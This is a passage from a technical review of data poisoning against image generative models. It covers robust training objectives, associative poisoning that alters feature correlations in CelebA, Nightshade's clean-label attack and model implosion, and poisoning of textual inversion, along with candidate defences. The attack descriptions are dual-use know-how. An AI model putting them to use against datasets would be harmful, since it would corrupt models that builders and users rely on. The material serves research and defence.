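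The 0.095 is only an upper bound. Luo and colleagues prove that the dependence on W₂² is unavoidable, but their explicit lower bound on the score error applies only when t₀ is below about 0.006, and its constant is roughly 8,000 times smaller than the upper bound's. If the attacker only inserts samples, a simpler argument often gives a tighter bound. The training density is then at least (1−ε)p everywhere, so the KL divergence from p to it can't exceed −log(1−ε), which is about 0.01 when ε is 1%, wherever the poison lies. The theorem is therefore most useful for small changes to many samples. Both bounds use the clean distribution as the first argument of the divergence, so they give little weight to outputs that were rare in the clean distribution but have become common.

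For images, the statistical term is a bigger problem than the shift. A 32-by-32 colour image has d = 3,072, and at t₀ = 0.1 the factor 1/t₀^(d/2) has more than 1,500 digits. Luo and colleagues show that if the data lie in a k-dimensional linear subspace, k replaces d in this term and the shift term stays the same. Photographs probably have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels, but they don't lie in a linear subspace.

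### Objectives that discount suspect samples

A training objective can limit the effect of poisoning by making suspicious samples count for less. The simplest way to compare such objectives is by their influence weights. An influence weight is the factor by which an objective multiplies a sample's contribution to the training gradient. Ordinary training gives every sample a weight of 1.

Schwank, McCormack and Drton (2025), in *Robust Score Matching*, use a median to learn scores. They work with exponential families, in which the log-density is a weighted sum of fixed functions. Fitting such a model's score means minimising a quadratic function whose coefficients are averages over the data. They split the data into blocks, compute these averages within each block, and take their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the block averages. Blocks with unusual averages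 get little weight. With 1,000 samples and ε = 5%, their rule of thumb gives 200 blocks of five, so the 50 poisoned samples can corrupt at most a quarter of the blocks.

The researchers tested the method on monthly rainfall at 30 weather stations around the Alps, replacing some of the records with random heavy-tailed values. The model learns which stations' rainfall is directly related. The researchers counted any link between stations on opposite sides of the Alps as false, because mountains block clouds.

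| Records replaced | False links, robust method | False links, standard method |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 8.1% | 17.8% |
| 20% | 10.5% | 22.4% |

The uncorrupted data gave no false links, so the method removed roughly half of the damage. However, the researchers set the number of blocks from the true contamination share, which a builder facing an attacker wouldn't know. Their proof that the estimate converges to the truth requires the poisoned share to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, which is consistent with the minimax result that a fixed share always leaves some error. The method doesn't carry over directly to a diffusion network because the network's loss isn't quadratic in its weights.

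For diffusion networks, Li and Dong (2026), in *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising*, propose a change of about one line of code. Let m be the squared error of the network's noise estimate, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level. (This m is unrelated to the training distribution.) The usual loss corresponds to a KL divergence at each denoising step. Replacing it with the squared Hellinger distance gives an influence weight of

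$$e^{-m/4}$$

A well-denoised image with m = 0.01 keeps a weight of 0.998, but the weight falls to 0.37 at m = 4 and 0.007 at m = 20. Another option, the negative exponential divergence, suppresses large errors somewhat more strongly.

Li and Dong trained small models on CIFAR10 after damaging a share of the images with patches of noise, blur, black-and-white specks, or changes in contrast. They measured FID against clean test images, so a model that reproduced the damage would score worse. The table gives means and standard deviations over three random seeds.

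| Damaged images | Standard loss | Hellinger | Negative exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.4 ± 12.3 | 31.8 ± 1.7 | 32.4 ± 2.4 |
| 10% | 48.8 ± 11.0 | 40.5 ± 5.7 | 39.8 ± 3.8 |
| 20% | 67.7 ± 32.6 | 66.5 ± 27.9 | 62.2 ± 18.3 |
| 30% | 93.0 ± 29.6 | 91.9 ± 33.4 | 77.5 ± 19.7 |

The headline improvement at 30% damage, from 93.0 to 77.5, came from the negative exponential divergence. Hellinger barely improved on the standard loss there, and both differences are smaller than the spread between seeds. In a separate comparison with two older robust losses, the new ones did much better, with Hellinger scoring 56.2 and the negative exponential 55.1, against 94.0 and 90.5. But that comparison used one seed and default settings for the older losses. Since Hellinger averaged 91.9 over three seeds, the seed seems to matter at least as much as the loss. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes,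 the negative exponential again did best at 30% damage, with 75.3 against 98.0, also from a single seed.

Robust VAEs can use the β-divergence in a similar way. (This differs from the better-known β-VAE, whose β multiplies the KL term in the VAE objective.) Maximum likelihood sums the gradients of log p(x) over the training samples. The β-divergence multiplies each gradient by p(x)^β and subtracts a correction for the bias this causes. In a VAE, it fits naturally in the reconstruction term. If the decoder's errors are Gaussian, the weight falls exponentially with the squared reconstruction error, much like Li and Dong's Hellinger weight. The theory is limited, though. In 2021, Wang and Tan knew of no error bounds for β-divergence estimators even in Huber's contaminated Gaussian model, which is far simpler than a VAE.

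### Rare genuine samples and poison that fits

All of these weights are lower for samples that the model fits poorly, so they can suppress genuine rare samples while leaving poison that fits well. In the one-dimensional example, if the current model is N(0,1) and β is 0.5, a sample at x has weight e^(−x²/4) relative to one at 0. Poison at 10 gets a weight of about 10⁻¹¹ and has almost no effect. A genuine sample at 3 gets 0.11, so training also mostly ignores the tails of the clean distribution. Poison centred on 1 gets 0.78 and influences the model almost as much as it would without weighting.

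The weights also depend on what the model has already learned. If training has produced the two-component mixture, with 5% of its probability around 10, the relative weight of a sample at 10 rises from 10⁻¹¹ to about 0.23. A weight based on denoising or reconstruction error can rise to 1, because a network that has learned to reconstruct a poisoned image well makes a small error on it. Poison made of many copies of one picture, or many pictures with the same stamp, may be easier to fit than varied genuine photographs, in which case the weights would increase the poison's share of the training signal.

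Li and Dong acknowledge that strong downweighting may suppress informative samples early in training and waste useful signal when contamination is mild, and they offer no guarantee about how much contamination the method can withstand. They suggest that it may partly mitigate poisoning, but they tested it only on random damage. Even some random damage, such as blur, should be hard for the weights to filter out, because a blurred image has little fine detail and the network can probably separate it from noise more easily than a sharp one. Because the experiments mixed all four kinds of damage, they can't show which ones the weights suppressed. They were also unlikely to reveal harm to rare groups, because all the classes in CIFAR10 are equally common.

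The objective that Dao and colleagues designed to discard outliers had to separate digits from photographs, which is easier than separating poisoned images from rare genuine ones. Suppose 1% of a face dataset shows people with a rare skin condition. Those images could be genuine, or an attacker could have inserted them. The training distribution is the same in both cases, so an objective that uses nothing else cannot keep the group when it is genuine and suppress it when it is poisoned. The Gaussian theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the clean data form a single bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of what photographs should look like, and learning one is the purpose of training a generative model. Telling the two cases apart takes outside information, such as where the images came from or a reference set collected separately.

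### Optimisation, real networks and prompts

The theorems about GANs assume that training finds the global optimum. This assumption can fail even with one parameter to learn, as it did for the total-variation GAN that diverged from the true mean. For diffusion models, Luo and colleagues prove their bound for an estimator that outputs noisy copies of training samples, mixed with draws from a broad Gaussian, rather than for a trained network. They prove that a neural network could approximate the estimator's scores, but leave open whether ordinary training would find such a network and what happens when the sampler takes a finite number of steps, as every real sampler does.

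None of these theorems deals with prompts, which may be the most serious omission for a text-to-image model. A prompt's vulnerability depends on ε_c, the poisoned share of the images with that caption, which was about 50% for the target class in Pan and colleagues' work. The total-variation guarantee stops at 25%, and at 50% even a median can move without limit. Vulnerability also depends on how hard it is for a network to match the prompt's words with its images. For a rare caption, an attacker may need only a few dozen images to outnumber the genuine ones, and a robust objective applied to that caption would then treat the genuine images as the outliers.

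## Changing how two features go together while each stays as common as before

Robust objectives discount samples that the model fits poorly, so they can do little about poison made of ordinary photographs. Associative poisoning, an attack that Mohus and colleagues published in November 2025, needs only such photographs. The attacker swaps some training images for others so that two chosen features occur together more or less often than before, while each feature stays exactly as common.

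Suppose an image either has or lacks each of two features. Four probabilities describe the pair completely: P₁₁ for both, P₁₀ for the first alone, P₀₁ for the second alone and P₀₀ for neither. The attack shifts a probability δ among them.

| | Second present | Second absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First present | P₁₁ + δ | P₁₀ − δ | P₁₁ + P₁₀ |
| First absent | P₀₁ − δ | P₀₀ + δ | P₀₁ + P₀₀ |
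| Total | P₁₁ + P₀₁ | P₁₀ + P₀₀ | 1 |

Every row and column gains δ once and loses it once, so the totals stay the same. A negative δ makes the features appear together less often. Mohus and colleagues call the shift ε, but this report uses ε for the contamination share. To make δ positive, the attacker replaces images that have only the first feature with images that have both, and images that have only the second with images that have neither. Each of these two kinds of replacement covers a share δ of the dataset, so the contamination share is 2δ.

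### Two measures of association

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no features. If the features have frequencies r and s, it is

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{P_{11}P_{00} - P_{10}P_{01}}{\sqrt{r(1-r)\,s(1-s)}}$$

MCC is zero when the features are independent, positive when they tend to occur together and negative when they tend to exclude each other. The shift changes the numerator to (P₁₁+δ)(P₀₀+δ) − (P₁₀−δ)(P₀₁−δ). This equals the old numerator plus δ, because the four probabilities add up to 1. The denominator contains only marginals, which the shift leaves unchanged, so MCC rises linearly with δ.

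Mutual information is the KL divergence from the actual joint distribution to the one the features would have if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{MI} = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_{i\cdot}\,P_{\cdot j}}$$

The dots mark marginals, so P₁· is r. Mutual information is never negative, and unlike MCC it doesn't show the direction of an association.

Mohus and colleagues prove that a positive shift raises both measures if the two features start out independent, and that a shift of P₁₀P₀₁ − P₁₁P₀₀ brings both measures to zero, whatever the starting point. An attacker can therefore create an association or erase a real one. Both theorems describe the training data, not a model's output.

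The main worked example uses CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. The attacker wants high cheekbones to go with being male.

| | Before | After a shift of 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Male only | 0.29 | 0 |
| High cheekbones only | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| *Frequency of high cheekbones* | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| *Frequency of male* | 0.42 | 0.42 |
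| *MCC* | −0.24 | 0.94 |
| *Mutual information* | 0.03 | 0.57 |

The largest possible shift is 0.29, because it leaves no men without high cheekbones. It raises the share of men with high cheekbones from 31% to 100% and lowers the share of women with them from 55% to 5%. The two features are independent at a shift of 0.059, so as the shift grows, the mutual information between them falls to zero and then rises.

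### How much of the change the models learned

The experiments used two generators at 64 by 64 pixels. Diffusion-GAN is a GAN that uses the noising process of diffusion models, and DDPM-IP is a diffusion model. The datasets were CelebA and Recipe1M, which pairs food photographs with their ingredients. For each combination, Mohus and colleagues trained ten clean and ten poisoned models from different random seeds, and each model took four to eight GPU-days. Attribute classifiers then labelled the generated images. The researchers compared the two groups of ten using the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all twenty results to check whether one group tends to rank higher.

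| Feature pair | Generator | MCC, clean models | MCC, poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion-GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| High cheekbones, male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| Olive oil, eggs | Diffusion-GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract, baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

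All six increases were statistically significant, although the one for olive oil and eggs was tiny. There is no result for DDPM-IP on the recipe photographs because its training was too unstable.

For cheekbones, the full-strength attack shifted the MCC of the training data by 1.18. The MCC of Diffusion-GAN's output shifted by 0.575, about half as much, and that of DDPM-IP's output by 0.224, about a fifth. Models trained on clean data also weakened the association, from an MCC of −0.24 in the training data to −0.135 in Diffusion-GAN's output and −0.063 in DDPM-IP's. So the models seem to weaken associations in general, and the smaller shifts in their output aren't evidence that they resisted the poison.

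Part of it comes from the measurement. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, set out how a classifier distorts the frequency of a feature. If it correctly labels a share α₁ of the images that have the feature and α₀ of those that don't, the frequency it reports is

$$\hat p = p\,\alpha_1 + (1-p)(1-\alpha_0)$$

In one study, which used about 9,000 hand-labelled images from each of two face GANs, even a gender classifier with about 97% accuracy misjudged the gender proportion by 5% of its true value. Correcting for the classifier's known error rates cut this error to 0.6%.

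Classifier errors distort measured associations more than measured frequencies. If two classifiers make independent mistakes, each one multiplies the covariance of the features by α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0.8 for a classifier that is right 90% of the time. With two such classifiers, a model that copied the poisoned CelebA data perfectly would appear to have an MCC of 0.60 instead of 0.94, while the measured frequency of high cheekbones would only go from 45% to 46%. But the same classifiers labelled the output of both generators, so their errors can't easily explain why DDPM-IP scored so much lower than Diffusion-GAN.

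The rest of the shortfall probably comes from the models themselves, which tend to produce combinations that their training data lack. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) trained GANs and VAEs on computer-drawn scenes of two objects, in which one pair of shapes appeared in only a quarter of the possible colours. With 16 combinations of shape and colour in total, the models mostly kept to this restriction. With 81, they drew the restricted shapes in every colour almost equally often, but the shapes' overall frequency stayed close to that in training. This is the reverse of associative poisoning, because probability moves from the combinations in the data to the missing ones while the marginals stay about the same. In a related test, networks of 3 million and 24 million weights behaved almost identically. Faces vary in far more ways than these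 scenes, so some of this shift probably happens with CelebA too.

Results for diffusion models are harder to reconcile. In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on simple drawings of a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. Of 2,000 generated drawings, only one had the sun and the shadow on the same side, although 30% lacked one of the elements and were excluded. The model did much worse at the exact relation between the sun's height and the shadow's length. The full-strength CelebA attack creates a rule of the easier kind, since no man in the training set lacks high cheekbones, so on this evidence DDPM-IP should have learned it better than an MCC of 0.161 suggests. One possible reason is that high cheekbones are a matter of degree, which makes them harder to identify in a 64-pixel photograph than a sun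 in a simple drawing, for the model as well as for the classifier.

### Smaller attacks and continuous features

An attacker who controls only part of the dataset has a proportionally smaller effect. Mixing two sets of data with the same marginals averages their MCCs, so poisoning 10% of CelebA at full strength would move the training MCC for cheekbones by about 0.12. Mohus and colleagues tested this on Diffusion-GAN with open mouths and lipstick, raising the attacker's share in steps of five percentage points, with ten models per step. Both measures rose roughly in line with the attacker's share. The difference from the clean models was significant at 10% control (p = 0.04) and at every higher level up to 30%, but not at 5% (p = 0.16).

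For features measured on a scale, such as the average amount of red in a picture, the attack works by swapping. If two samples exchange their values of the second feature, Y, and keep their values of the first, X, the covariance changes by

$$\frac{1}{n}\,(X_i - X_j)(Y_j - Y_i)$$

Swapping a feature's values between two samples leaves the set of values of each feature unchanged. An attacker who keeps making swaps that raise the correlation ends up with both features in the same order, which gives the highest correlation their values allow. Mohus and colleagues prove that, unlike with correlation, the two samples alone don't determine whether a swap raises mutual information, because that also depends on how the rest of the data are distributed.

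This version worked poorly in practice. The researchers ran six attacks on CelebA, trying to strengthen and to weaken the correlation between each pair of average colours. On Diffusion-GAN, only the attempt to weaken the red-green correlation had a significant effect. Colours in photographs are already strongly correlated, which leaves little room to strengthen the correlation. On DDPM-IP, two attempts to weaken a correlation succeeded, but the attempt to strengthen the green-blue correlation significantly lowered it. That attempt also raised the average of both colours, so it failed to keep the marginals fixed.

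### How well hidden the attack is

Mohus and colleagues rank two levels of attack above those that counting the samples would reveal. To detect an attack that makes a feature more common, the defender needs to know the correct frequency of that feature. Associative poisoning changes neither the count nor the frequency of any single feature, so the defender needs to know how often features should occur together. The researchers call this last requirement unrealistic because the resources required grow exponentially.

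This is true of the full joint distribution, since forty yes-or-no attributes have 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, about a trillion. But the attack changes a pair of features, and forty attributes form only 780 pairs. A laptop could calculate the joint probabilities for all of these pairs in seconds. According to the paper's explanation of how to compute mutual information, d features have (2d)² joint probabilities, or 6,400 for CelebA, and these can be calculated exactly.

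The experimental evidence that poisoning leaves each feature's frequency in the generated images unchanged is also weaker than it looks. Mohus and colleagues report how often high cheekbones appear in the output of twenty Diffusion-GAN models, ten clean and ten poisoned. The frequencies range from 6% to 51%, with a median of 21%, compared with 45% in the training data. With that much scatter, a difference of several percentage points between the two groups could easily go undetected, so the lack of a significant difference (p = 0.31) is little evidence that the frequency stayed the same.

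Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) partly explain such scatter in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*. They trained clean generators on CelebA and compared attribute frequencies in the output with those in held-out photographs. For clear-cut attributes, including male, the average gap for a large diffusion model fell as low as 0.7 percentage points. For attributes without a sharp boundary, including high cheekbones, open mouth and lipstick, it never fell below 3.25 points, because many faces lie close to the classifier's dividing line and a slight change in the images moves them across it. Even so, a gap of more than 20 points is far larger than those they found, so either the GAN or its classifier was performing badly.

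Significance tests by Mohus and colleagues show a difference in FID, a quality score, between clean and poisoned models in three of the six comparisons, although they describe the scores as nearly identical. The poisoned GANs scored worse than the clean ones for both CelebA pairs (p = 0.04 for open mouth and lipstick, below 0.001 for cheekbones and male), but better for vanilla extract and baking soda. The researchers reply that a real victim wouldn't have ten clean models to compare with. This seems right, because someone who has never seen the normal FID couldn't tell that it was slightly raised.

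The size of the strongest attack is a bigger problem for the attacker. It replaces 70,170 of 121,599 training images, or 58%, so for most datasets the attacker would have to be the supplier. The attacker also needs a source of replacement images. Mohus and colleagues took theirs from a held-out fifth of CelebA, about 40,500 photographs, of which about 5,300 should show men with high cheekbones. The attack needs 35,085 of those, so each would have to appear about seven times, and a search for duplicates would find the copies. Mohus and colleagues acknowledge that the held-out set limits the size of the attack unless the attacker reuses images. An attacker with a large enough stock of photographs wouldn't need to reuse any.

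The attack requires replacing much less data when one of the features is rare. Mohus and colleagues mention linking a diagnosis to one gender as a possible aim. Suppose 2% of the scans in a medical dataset show a disease, and half of all patients, with or without it, are men. Making every diseased patient male takes a shift of 0.01, which replaces 2% of the dataset. The share of men among diseased patients rises from 50% to 100%, but MCC only reaches 0.14 and mutual information 0.014. A generator might fail to learn such a rare association, and nobody has tested this. If it did learn it, both measures would show only a small change even though no women in the generated data had the disease.

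### Checking pairs against a trusted set

A defender who has a reference set can compare every pair directly. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023) introduced Paired-attribute Divergence, which computes the KL divergence between two image sets' joint distributions for each pair of attributes, then averages the results. If the scores for "baby" and "beard" each match but the score for the pair doesn't, the generator is probably generating babies with beards. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) computes a newer version from a text list of attributes, so nobody has to label the images by hand. Both metrics compare generated images with the training set, so a defender has to replace that set with trusted images. Because one bad pair among 780 hardly changes the average, it also helps to look at each pair separately.

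Checking features in pairs can miss a change that involves three or more. Suppose three features each occur in half the images, and the third is present exactly when one of the other two is present without the other. Any two of them are independent, but any two also determine the third. An attacker could plant this pattern without changing any pairwise table, and forty attributes have 9,880 triples to check. Mohus and colleagues extend their theory to several features by changing one pair after another, which a pairwise check should still catch. They didn't test this extension on a model because too few replacement images have the right combination of many features.

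Features that nobody thought to list are harder to check. An attacker might link a skin tone to a type of background, or a brand of car to bad weather. A neural network can help by supplying the features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal description of an image as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and many of these items match recognisable concepts. *LatentDiff* (2026) compares image datasets using a sparse autoencoder and an estimate of how much more common each kind of image is in one set than in the other. In the CelebA attack, men with high cheekbones become 3.2 times as common, which such an estimate could detect if the dictionary captured cheekbones. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes measuring correlations between dictionary items in text, and describes the search for arbitrary correlations in unlabelled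 text as relatively unexplored. A dictionary of 10,000 items has about 50 million pairs. Computing all their correlations is feasible, but a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 2.5 million pairs in clean data.

### Flagging and resampling

Mohus and colleagues propose a defence but do not test it. The defender computes mutual information, or a similar measure, for every pair of labelled features in the training set and flags the pairs with extreme values. An expert could then review the flagged pairs, or the defender could check them against a small trusted dataset. For each flagged pair, the defender makes the features independent by resampling the data, relabelling some of it or applying associative poisoning in reverse.

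The researchers list three weaknesses. The method needs labels, which many datasets lack. Making several pairs of features independent could require discarding a lot of data. Genuine associations may also be stronger than planted ones. For example, having a beard and being male would be among the first pairs flagged in any set of faces, and making them independent would give the generator as many bearded women as bearded men.

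Flagging extreme values would also miss attacks that weaken a real association. A shift of 0.059 in CelebA erases the link between cheekbones and gender, leaving the pair with a mutual information of zero, like any two unrelated features. A repair should aim for the clean association rather than independence, since forcing the full-strength attack's MCC from 0.94 down to zero would still leave it different from the clean value of −0.24. A defender with a trustworthy estimate of each pair's clean MCC can solve both problems by flagging departures from that estimate and resampling back towards it. For a handful of important pairs, a few hundred carefully sourced images would expose a change as large as the one in CelebA, so Mohus and colleagues are too pessimistic about these pairs when they call guaranteed clean datasets unrealistic. However, lipstick and open mouths would go together differently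 in passport photographs and celebrity portraits even without an attack, so the defender needs images from the same kind of source as the training data, collected by a route that the attacker couldn't reach.

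## Breaking the link between words and images

Associative poisoning changes which visual features occur together. In a text-to-image model, an attacker can also change which images go with which words. A model that has learned one false pairing draws the wrong thing for that word but can still draw almost everything else correctly.

Most research on breaking the link between words and images has used latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion and its larger successor SDXL. In these models, a VAE's encoder compresses each training image into a small array of numbers, called its latent. A text encoder turns the caption into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. The diffusion network learns to remove noise from latents instead of pixels. Its cross-attention layers compare each region of the noisy latent with each word vector and draw most on the words that match the region best. The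 network learns in these layers to associate "bird" with beaks and feathers.

### Why a single concept is an easy target

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) argued that the difficulty of poisoning a diffusion model depends on how many training images it has for the targeted concept, meaning a word such as "dog" that names what a picture shows. Before then, the usual view was that poisoned images would have to make up nearly 20% of the whole training set. Most concepts have far fewer images than that. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of captioned web images chosen for their looks, over 92% of concepts each appear with fewer than 0.04% of the images, which the paper calls concept sparsity.

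An ideal learner's output for a prompt depends on ε_c, the poisoned share of the images with that caption. If a set of 50,000 images contains at most 20 genuine images of a concept, adding 40 poisoned ones with the same caption makes ε_c at least two thirds, although they are only about 0.08% of the whole set.

Researchers at the University of Chicago first tried dirty-label poison, which pairs pictures with mismatched captions. Between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs were enough to corrupt a concept. Their optimised attack, Nightshade, needed only 50 to 100 images on SDXL.

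The researchers got these counts by poisoning the further training of a finished model, because a university can't afford to train SDXL from scratch. Further training uses a far smaller dataset, so the counts don't show that 100 images could corrupt "dog" in a model trained from scratch on hundreds of millions. The full LAION-Aesthetics collection has about 120 million images, and 0.04% of that is 48,000. Against that many genuine images, 100 poisoned ones would give an ε_c of about 0.2%. (Experiments on backdoors in language models have found that the number of poisoned samples needed is nearly constant regardless of dataset size, but that is a different kind of attack.) The literature as a whole has the same limitation, since a review in *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) finds that attacks on text-to-image models mostly target fine-tuning. The threat is still realistic, because builders regularly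 fine-tune finished models.

### How Nightshade shifts an image

Nightshade is a clean-label poison. The attacker keeps the accurate caption on a picture of a dog but computes a hard-to-notice pixel change that moves the picture's latent towards that of, for example, a cat. The diffusion network trains on latents rather than pixels, so it still receives a mismatched pair, with the word "dog" attached to a partly cat-like latent.

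The optimised images are more potent partly because they all change the model in a similar way. Ordinary mismatched pairs have captions that mention other things and pictures that vary a lot, so their effects partly cancel out. Nightshade uses captions that centre on the target word and optimises its images towards typical pictures of the wrong concept, which a diffusion model can generate.

Shan and colleagues measured success by prompting the poisoned model with the concept and classifying the resulting images with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. They also asked people to judge the images.

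The damage spreads to related words. A model with a poisoned "dog" also fails on prompts such as "puppy" and "husky", so a user can't avoid the poison by choosing a related word. This happens because the text encoder gives related words similar vectors, and the cross-attention layers can't easily treat similar vectors very differently. Unrelated words are mostly safe when the attacker poisons only one concept. In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20,000 images, 200 of them poisoned to turn fish into bicycles. The model still drew birds normally.

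### What happens when many concepts are poisoned at once

Shan and colleagues also found that enough simultaneous attacks on different concepts stop a model from producing meaningful images, even for words nobody attacked. Ding and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, called this "model implosion" and tried to explain it.

They treat cross-attention training as a problem of matching two graphs. In the text graph, each point is a caption's embedding (its list of numbers), and the edges record how similar two captions are. The image graph does the same for pictures. Training has to find a map from the text graph to the image graph, and the training pairs are the matches it knows in advance. A good map should send each caption to a picture that fits it, and similar captions to similar pictures. Alignment difficulty (AD) measures how badly the N training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) violate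 these two expectations:

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i D(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\lambda}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\left|\,D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k) - D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\right|$$

The left-hand sum is the average mismatch between a picture and its own caption. The right-hand sum compares the distance between two pictures with the distance between their captions, for every pair of samples. Ding and colleagues compute every distance from CLIP embeddings, scale it between 0 and 1, and set λ to 0.8.

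Their theorem assumes an idealised dataset, in which two images or two captions are at distance 0 if they belong to the same concept and 1 if they don't. The attacker poisons a fixed number of samples per concept. The theorem guarantees that some choice of poison makes AD rise with the number of poisoned concepts.

This is a fairly weak statement because, with a fixed number of poisoned pairs per concept, attacking more concepts also means more poison in total, and each extra mismatched pair tends to raise the left-hand sum. The theorem doesn't show that spreading a given amount of poison over more concepts is worse than concentrating it, and it doesn't cover the trained model.

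Ding and colleagues conjecture that once AD exceeds what the network can learn, the network averages over conflicting pairings, producing a latent that decodes to nothing recognisable. They can't say at what AD this happens, because the threshold depends on the architecture and the embeddings. They also conjecture that poisoning a single concept barely changes AD, so the network learns the false pairing as easily as it would a true one.

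To test the conjecture, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs with 40 poisoned samples for each attacked concept. An image counted as accurate if its CLIP score with the prompt exceeded 0.236, a threshold chosen so that 90% of a clean model's images pass. The table gives accuracy on unpoisoned concepts.

| Concepts poisoned | Share of data poisoned | AD, mismatched pairs | Accuracy, mismatched pairs | AD, Nightshade | Accuracy, Nightshade |
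|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 90.0% | 0.441 | 90.0% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 65.6% | 0.446 | 71.7% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 43.5% | 0.453 | 62.5% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 34.0% | 0.465 | 54.8% |

Implosion looks real. With mismatched pairs for 100 concepts, the model scored 65.6% on untouched concepts and 63.8% on poisoned ones, so the attack was no longer targeted. Models trained from scratch on 150,000 pairs showed the same decline, and so did SDXL. Stable Diffusion 2.1 lost image quality more than accuracy. With 100 concepts poisoned, its accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 85.4%, but the share of its images that passed an aesthetic threshold fell from 95% to 29%, and many of its images were a single block of colour.

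AD is less convincing as the explanation. For each kind of poison, accuracy falls as AD rises, but poisoning 100 concepts with mismatched pairs and 500 with Nightshade images gives almost the same AD (0.470 and 0.465) and accuracies 11 points apart. One likely reason is that Nightshade distorts the VAE's latents, while AD uses CLIP, which still encodes the image as a fairly ordinary dog. The measured rise in AD also comes entirely from the average mismatch, since the right-hand sum fell slightly as the number of concepts grew. Much of the table would fit a simpler explanation, that more wrong captions do more harm.

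CIFAR10, where the ten class names serve as prompts, provides the best evidence against that simpler account. Poisoning eight classes made 32% of the training data false, yet the model still drew the two clean classes correctly 87.4% of the time, compared with 96.4% for an unpoisoned model. The ImageNet test used a model fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs from 100 of the dataset's 1,000 classes. Making half of these pairs false cut accuracy on the clean classes from 73.5% to 56.7%, and making all of them false cut it to 19.0%. So the variety of words probably matters as well as the amount of poison. But the CIFAR10 results are erratic, since accuracy on the clean classes was only 62.0% when two classes were poisoned. A better test would hold the total amount of poison fixed and vary only the number of concepts.

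An imploded model is hard to repair. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the model with 500 Nightshade concepts on up to 30,000 clean pairs. Accuracy over all concepts rose from 56.6% to 73.3%, still far below 90%, and most of the gain came in the first 10,000 pairs. They recommend going back to the last version saved before the attack.

### The frozen image encoder

Training or updating a latent diffusion model normally leaves the VAE's encoder unchanged. All the Stable Diffusion 1 models use the same VAE, and version 2 kept the encoder and changed only the decoder. SDXL uses a retrained VAE. An attacker could try to poison the VAE's training data instead, but Ding and colleagues expect this to have little effect because builders rarely retrain the VAE.

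A frozen encoder also helps the attacker. If its weights are public, anyone can compute in advance the encoded version of an image that the diffusion network will receive, and Nightshade depends on this. But pixel changes tuned to one encoder may have much less effect on another.

### Poisoning models trained on a few images

Personalisation teaches a trained model a new subject, such as a particular toy or an artist's style, from a handful of pictures. The poisoner is often the owner of the pictures, who uses a tool such as Glaze or Mist to stop other people's models from imitating them. The owner may be able to poison every picture in the set, so the sparsity argument isn't needed. The pixel changes only have to make the pictures hard to learn from.

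In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied how this works in textual inversion, the lightest form of personalisation, which leaves the model unchanged and learns one new word vector for the subject. They found that poison acts mainly at the low and middle noise levels, up to about level 600 of the 1,000 used in training.

Their explanation starts from how the word vector is learned. When the latent contains no noise, the network has nothing to estimate the noise from, so its best estimate is zero. At the highest noise level, the input is nearly all noise, and the network can return it unchanged. Neither output depends on the prompt, so the word vector can reduce the error only at the levels in between. Many poisons work by raising this same denoising error, so they are concentrated at those levels.

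To see where poison acts within the picture, researchers replaced the new word vector with random ones and mapped how much the noise estimate changed in each region. The word mainly affected the object after training on clean pictures, but its influence spread far into the background after training on poisoned ones. Similarly, training on clean pictures reduced the training error mostly inside the object, while training on poisoned pictures reduced it by the same proportion inside and outside.

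These findings suggested three countermeasures: compress the pictures as JPEGs, train only at high noise levels, and ignore errors outside the object. The researchers tested them on 101 subjects with six kinds of poison. The scores measure how similar the generated pictures are to the clean originals, according to an image-recognition network, and higher is better.

| Training method | Clean pictures | Poisoned pictures, average |
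|---|---|---|
| Ordinary textual inversion | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Noise levels from 600 up | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Ignoring the background | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| JPEG and noise levels from 600 up | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| All three (noise levels from 500 up) | 0.48 | 0.46 |

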